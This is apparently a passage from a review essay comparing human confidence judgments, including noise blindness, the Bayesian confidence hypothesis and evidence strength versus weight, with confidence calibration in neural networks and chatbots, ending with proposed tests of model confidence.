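In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) gave the tilt task to image-recognition networks. These networks have no model of their own errors, so they can't be blind to part of those errors in the sense Herce Castañón and colleagues mean. Yet the networks became more confident, as people do, when the researchers raised contrast and variability together and kept accuracy at about 70%.

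A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer's evidence in each trial is a number, and positive numbers favour the right answer. If the numbers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the observer is right 84% of the time. Doubling both the average and the standard deviation leaves accuracy unchanged, but the numbers tend to be further from zero. An observer who reports high confidence whenever the number is above 2 or below −2 will do so in 16% of trials in the first case and 52% in the second.

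Shekhar and Rahnev found this pattern inside the networks. Higher contrast moved the evidence for the two answers further apart, and greater variability made the evidence more spread out. Their simulations also reproduced people's neglect of the hint, because a fixed shift towards one answer changes fewer decisions when the evidence is more spread out.

This shows that noise blindness isn't needed to produce the effect, but people might still have it. In the colour task of Boldt and colleagues, stronger and more variable colours made the networks more confident but people less confident. Noise blindness doesn't predict people's loss of confidence either, so neither explanation accounts for all the human results.

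A task with nothing to combine, such as judging a single striped patch under visual noise, would help separate the two explanations. Shekhar and Rahnev's networks also did this task, but nobody had yet tried it on people. With one patch, overconfidence should largely disappear if it comes from neglecting errors in combining, but remain if it comes from fixed thresholds and more spread-out evidence. The reverse test would keep the eight patches the same and make combining harder, for instance by having people remember a list of digits during the task. Under noise blindness, accuracy should then fall but confidence should not. An explanation based on changes in the picture gives no reason to expect this.

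The network result is also relevant to whether confidence is a response to uncertainty or a habit of expression. A system can take in the evidence on every trial, have no learned style of sounding sure, and still become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### The Bayesian confidence hypothesis

According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, confidence reflects a person's estimate of the probability that their choice is correct, given the evidence. People needn't report that probability as a number, but if they estimate the same probability in two situations, they should be equally confident in both.

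Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested this with tilted shapes from two categories. In the more revealing of their two tasks, both categories centred on horizontal, but tilts had a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the broad one. If a viewer reads a tilt of 8° with perfect accuracy, the shape has an 88% probability of belonging to the broad category. If the viewer's readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10°, the same reading makes the narrow category slightly more likely, at 56%. So viewers have to consider how well they can see even to choose the more likely category.

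Eleven people each made 4,320 judgments over the two tasks, at six levels of visibility, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Adler and Ma then compared mathematical rules for turning the picture into a rating. A rule that ignored visibility fitted badly, so people use their uncertainty. But the Bayesian rule, even with random noise added to help it, fitted worse than simpler rules in which the thresholds for each rating shift along a straight line or a simple curve as visibility falls. The differences were 1,398 and 1,167 points, on a scale where more than 5 counts as very strong evidence.

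So people use uncertainty, but not exactly as Bayesian theory requires. The simple rules were designed to come close to the Bayesian rule, and Adler and Ma accept that one could call the behaviour "approximately Bayesian".

Most of these experiments offer two possible answers, so they leave open whether confidence depends on how likely the best answer is or on how far it is ahead of the next one. With two answers, each of these determines the other, because a 70% chance for one answer leaves 30% for the other. With three answers, the lead can change while the best answer's probability stays the same. If the probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0%, or 50%, 25% and 25%, the best answer has a 50% chance in both cases, but its lead is zero in the first and 25 points in the second.

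Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, used this difference. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots, which stood for three groups of people in coloured shirts, and a black dot, which stood for a person whose shirt colour they couldn't see. They decided which group that person belonged to and rated their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

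In all three experiments, each with 11 to 13 people, a rule based on the lead predicted these ratings better than a rule based on the probability of the best answer. The margins were 391, 541 and 100 points on a standard measure of fit. A rule based on how widely the probability was spread over all three answers did worst. In the third experiment, which had the smallest margin, people learned the right answer after each trial, but there were also more easy cases on which the rules agree.

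These people rated confidence rather than stating a probability, so they may have understood "confidence" differently from the theorists. A language model that learned from human writing could pick up the same sense of the word. Suppose one version of a question about the Tarnfield handbook gives 24 and 20 days' leave a 50% chance each, and another gives 24 days a 50% chance and 22 and 20 days 25% each. A model that reports a lower figure for 24 days in the first version may be reporting how far 24 days is ahead of the next most likely answer, rather than its probability, which is the same in both.

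### More information and more confidence

Research on everyday judgment uses written evidence, which is closer to what a language model reads. Griffin and Tversky set out an influential account of confidence in their 1992 paper *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. According to the summary in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, people pay too much attention to the strength of information (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how statistically reliable it is). This makes them overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others.

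Coin tosses illustrate the distinction. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and the favoured side comes up 60% of the time. Four heads in four tosses is an extreme result from a small sample, and it gives a probability of 84% that the coin favours heads. Eighteen heads in 30 tosses is only 60% heads, but it gives a probability of 92%. Someone who judges mainly by strength, here the proportion of heads, will be overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second.

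In the market study's two experiments, people traded in a laboratory market. Strength and weight affected their over- and underconfidence, and the traders lacked the self-insight to avoid trading when they were biased.

Boldt and colleagues point out that "reliability" can mean different things. This may explain why the colour experiment, in which a form of reliability had more influence than strength, appears to contradict Griffin and Tversky. They cite an experiment by Kvam and Pleskac in which strength had three times as much influence on confidence as weight, but weight there meant the amount of evidence, not its variability. People may respond well to visible disagreement within the evidence but badly to sample size. Tests of models should therefore vary the two separately, for example by changing the number of reports in one set of questions and how much the reports disagree in another.

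More information can also raise confidence without improving judgments. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), Oskamp had psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates read a case study about a man named Kidd in several parts. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they answered five-option questions about his personality and rated the chance that each answer was right, from 20% to 100%. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. As they read more, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't. The three groups gave similar ratings, so professional training didn't prevent this.

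Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a milder form of the same pattern in three studies. More information improved accuracy, but it raised confidence more. They suggest that people don't adjust for the limits on how much information they can use effectively. This resembles noise blindness, in which people also judge the evidence and overlook their own difficulty in using it.

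Taking evidence away can also fail to lower confidence. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and others the arguments for both. People who saw one side made predictions biased towards that side, and were more confident but generally less accurate than those who saw both.

The Qwen and Kimi models had a similar fault. Their internal confidence rose with each relevant paragraph, even when the decisive one was missing. This doesn't show that people and models share a mechanism, because in the legal disputes the missing side would have argued against the first, so leaving it out made the case seem more consistent as well as making it shorter.

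### People and models on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with commercial chatbots in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. All the models are now old. The table gives the AUROC for each task (0.5 is chance).

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| American football results (late 2023) | 0.52 | ChatGPT-3.5 0.55, Bard 0.60 |
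| Oscar winners (March 2024) | 0.58 | ChatGPT-3.5 0.75, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 0.58 |
| Recognising sketches (mid-2024) | 0.79 | ChatGPT-4 0.76, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.74 |
| Hard trivia (early 2025) | 0.50 | GPT-4o 0.57, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.62, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.65, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.48 |
| Facts about an unnamed university (March 2025) | 0.52 | GPT-4o 0.54, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.58, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.52, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.54 |

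The models did about as well as people and sometimes better, though neither was much above chance on most of the tasks. These scores measure discrimination, and the five studies didn't change the evidence within a question. But three of the studies came close to testing responsiveness by asking for an overall estimate before and after the task, since doing a task provides evidence about how well it is going. These are the averages for the 20 sketches.

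| | Correct | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while the models' became less accurate. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use cues from the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models almost certainly lack these.

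The later studies don't support such a sharp contrast. On the 22 trivia questions, people predicted they would get 11.2 right on average, got 11.5, and afterwards estimated 9.7, a lower score than guessing would achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 16.2 right, and its estimate became more accurate, rising from 14.1 to 15.1. On the questions about the university, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 19.3 right, but its estimate became less accurate, rising from 18.9 to 20.3. The signal that forms inside Gemma 3 27B just after it answers suggests that some models have a counterpart to the feeling that an answer came easily, although nobody had looked for one in the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested.

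In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing one source of uncertainty. They asked 87 people and GPT-4 about the geography, culture, nature and history of Japan in three formats. For example, they asked whether Lake Biwa is the largest lake in Japan, which of four listed lakes is the largest, and which lake is the largest with no options given. The people answered in autumn 2023. GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered the whole set 87 times in December 2025.

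| Format | People: accuracy | People: confidence | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four options | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open answer | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that human confidence followed accuracy closely and GPT-4's did not. Across the 60 questions, the correlation between average confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. On the 20 questions with four options, GPT-4 was more confident when wrong (99%) than when right (96%). But it got only two or three of them wrong in a typical run, so this result is based on very few questions.

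How well GPT-4 responded to the change of format depends on whether the falls in accuracy and confidence are measured in percentage points or log-odds. From four options to an open answer, people's accuracy fell by 21 points and their confidence by 14, while GPT-4's fell by 10 and 4. In log-odds, people's accuracy fell by 0.91 and their confidence by 0.61, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by 0.73 and its confidence by 0.89. By that measure GPT-4 responded fully, though because of rounding, its confidence could have fallen by anything from about 0.65 to 1.15. From two options to an open answer, GPT-4's confidence fell by only about half as much as its accuracy in log-odds, and people's by about three quarters as much. So the evidence that GPT-4 was too confident throughout is much stronger than the evidence that it failed to respond to the change of format.

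The order of the questions also makes the human results harder to interpret. People answered the open questions first, then those with two options, then those with four, so an earlier question could remind them of an answer or suggest one. This may be why they did as well with four options as with two. GPT-4's answers in one format couldn't affect its answers in another.

### What carries over to models

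The most useful technique to borrow from these experiments is matching conditions for accuracy. A tester could shorten a model's documents until it answers 75% of a set of questions correctly, then restore the documents and blur or garble them until it again answers 75% correctly. The model's average confidence should be the same both times. The tester doesn't need to calculate the right probability for any single question. If average confidence is 78% with short documents and 92% with garbled ones, the model responds to one source of uncertainty better than to the other.

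De Gardelle and Mamassian had people choose which of two judgments was more likely to be right. This method could help with saturation, because a model that reports 95% for both answers would still have to choose between them. The tester would need to vary the order, because people in that experiment tended to favour the first judgment of each pair. However, the model sees both cases together and can work out what has changed.

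Noise blindness also suggests a test. In the two-box problem, adding pairs of independent, equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other leaves the probability of the red box unchanged but gives the model more evidence to combine. The tester would ask the model how sure it is of its calculation. If its calculations get worse as the pairs are added but its confidence in them stays the same, it has the fault that Herce Castañón and colleagues found in people.

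The analogy is weakest for noise. A viewer who sees a faint pattern for 150 milliseconds gets a different impression each time, whereas a model receives the same text each time. Blurring a picture for a vision-language model is a closer match, and in that case an additive rule for combining the picture with a text described the models' preferences fairly well. People also take their own slowness as a sign of difficulty. A model that answers immediately has no such sign, but if a model reasons first, the length of its reasoning could serve the same purpose.

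Repeated runs of a model are more like one person answering many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like a group of people. In the Japanese study, average confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points between people and about 1 point between the 87 runs of GPT-4. Those runs show how consistent GPT-4 is, but a claim about models in general would require testing many different models.
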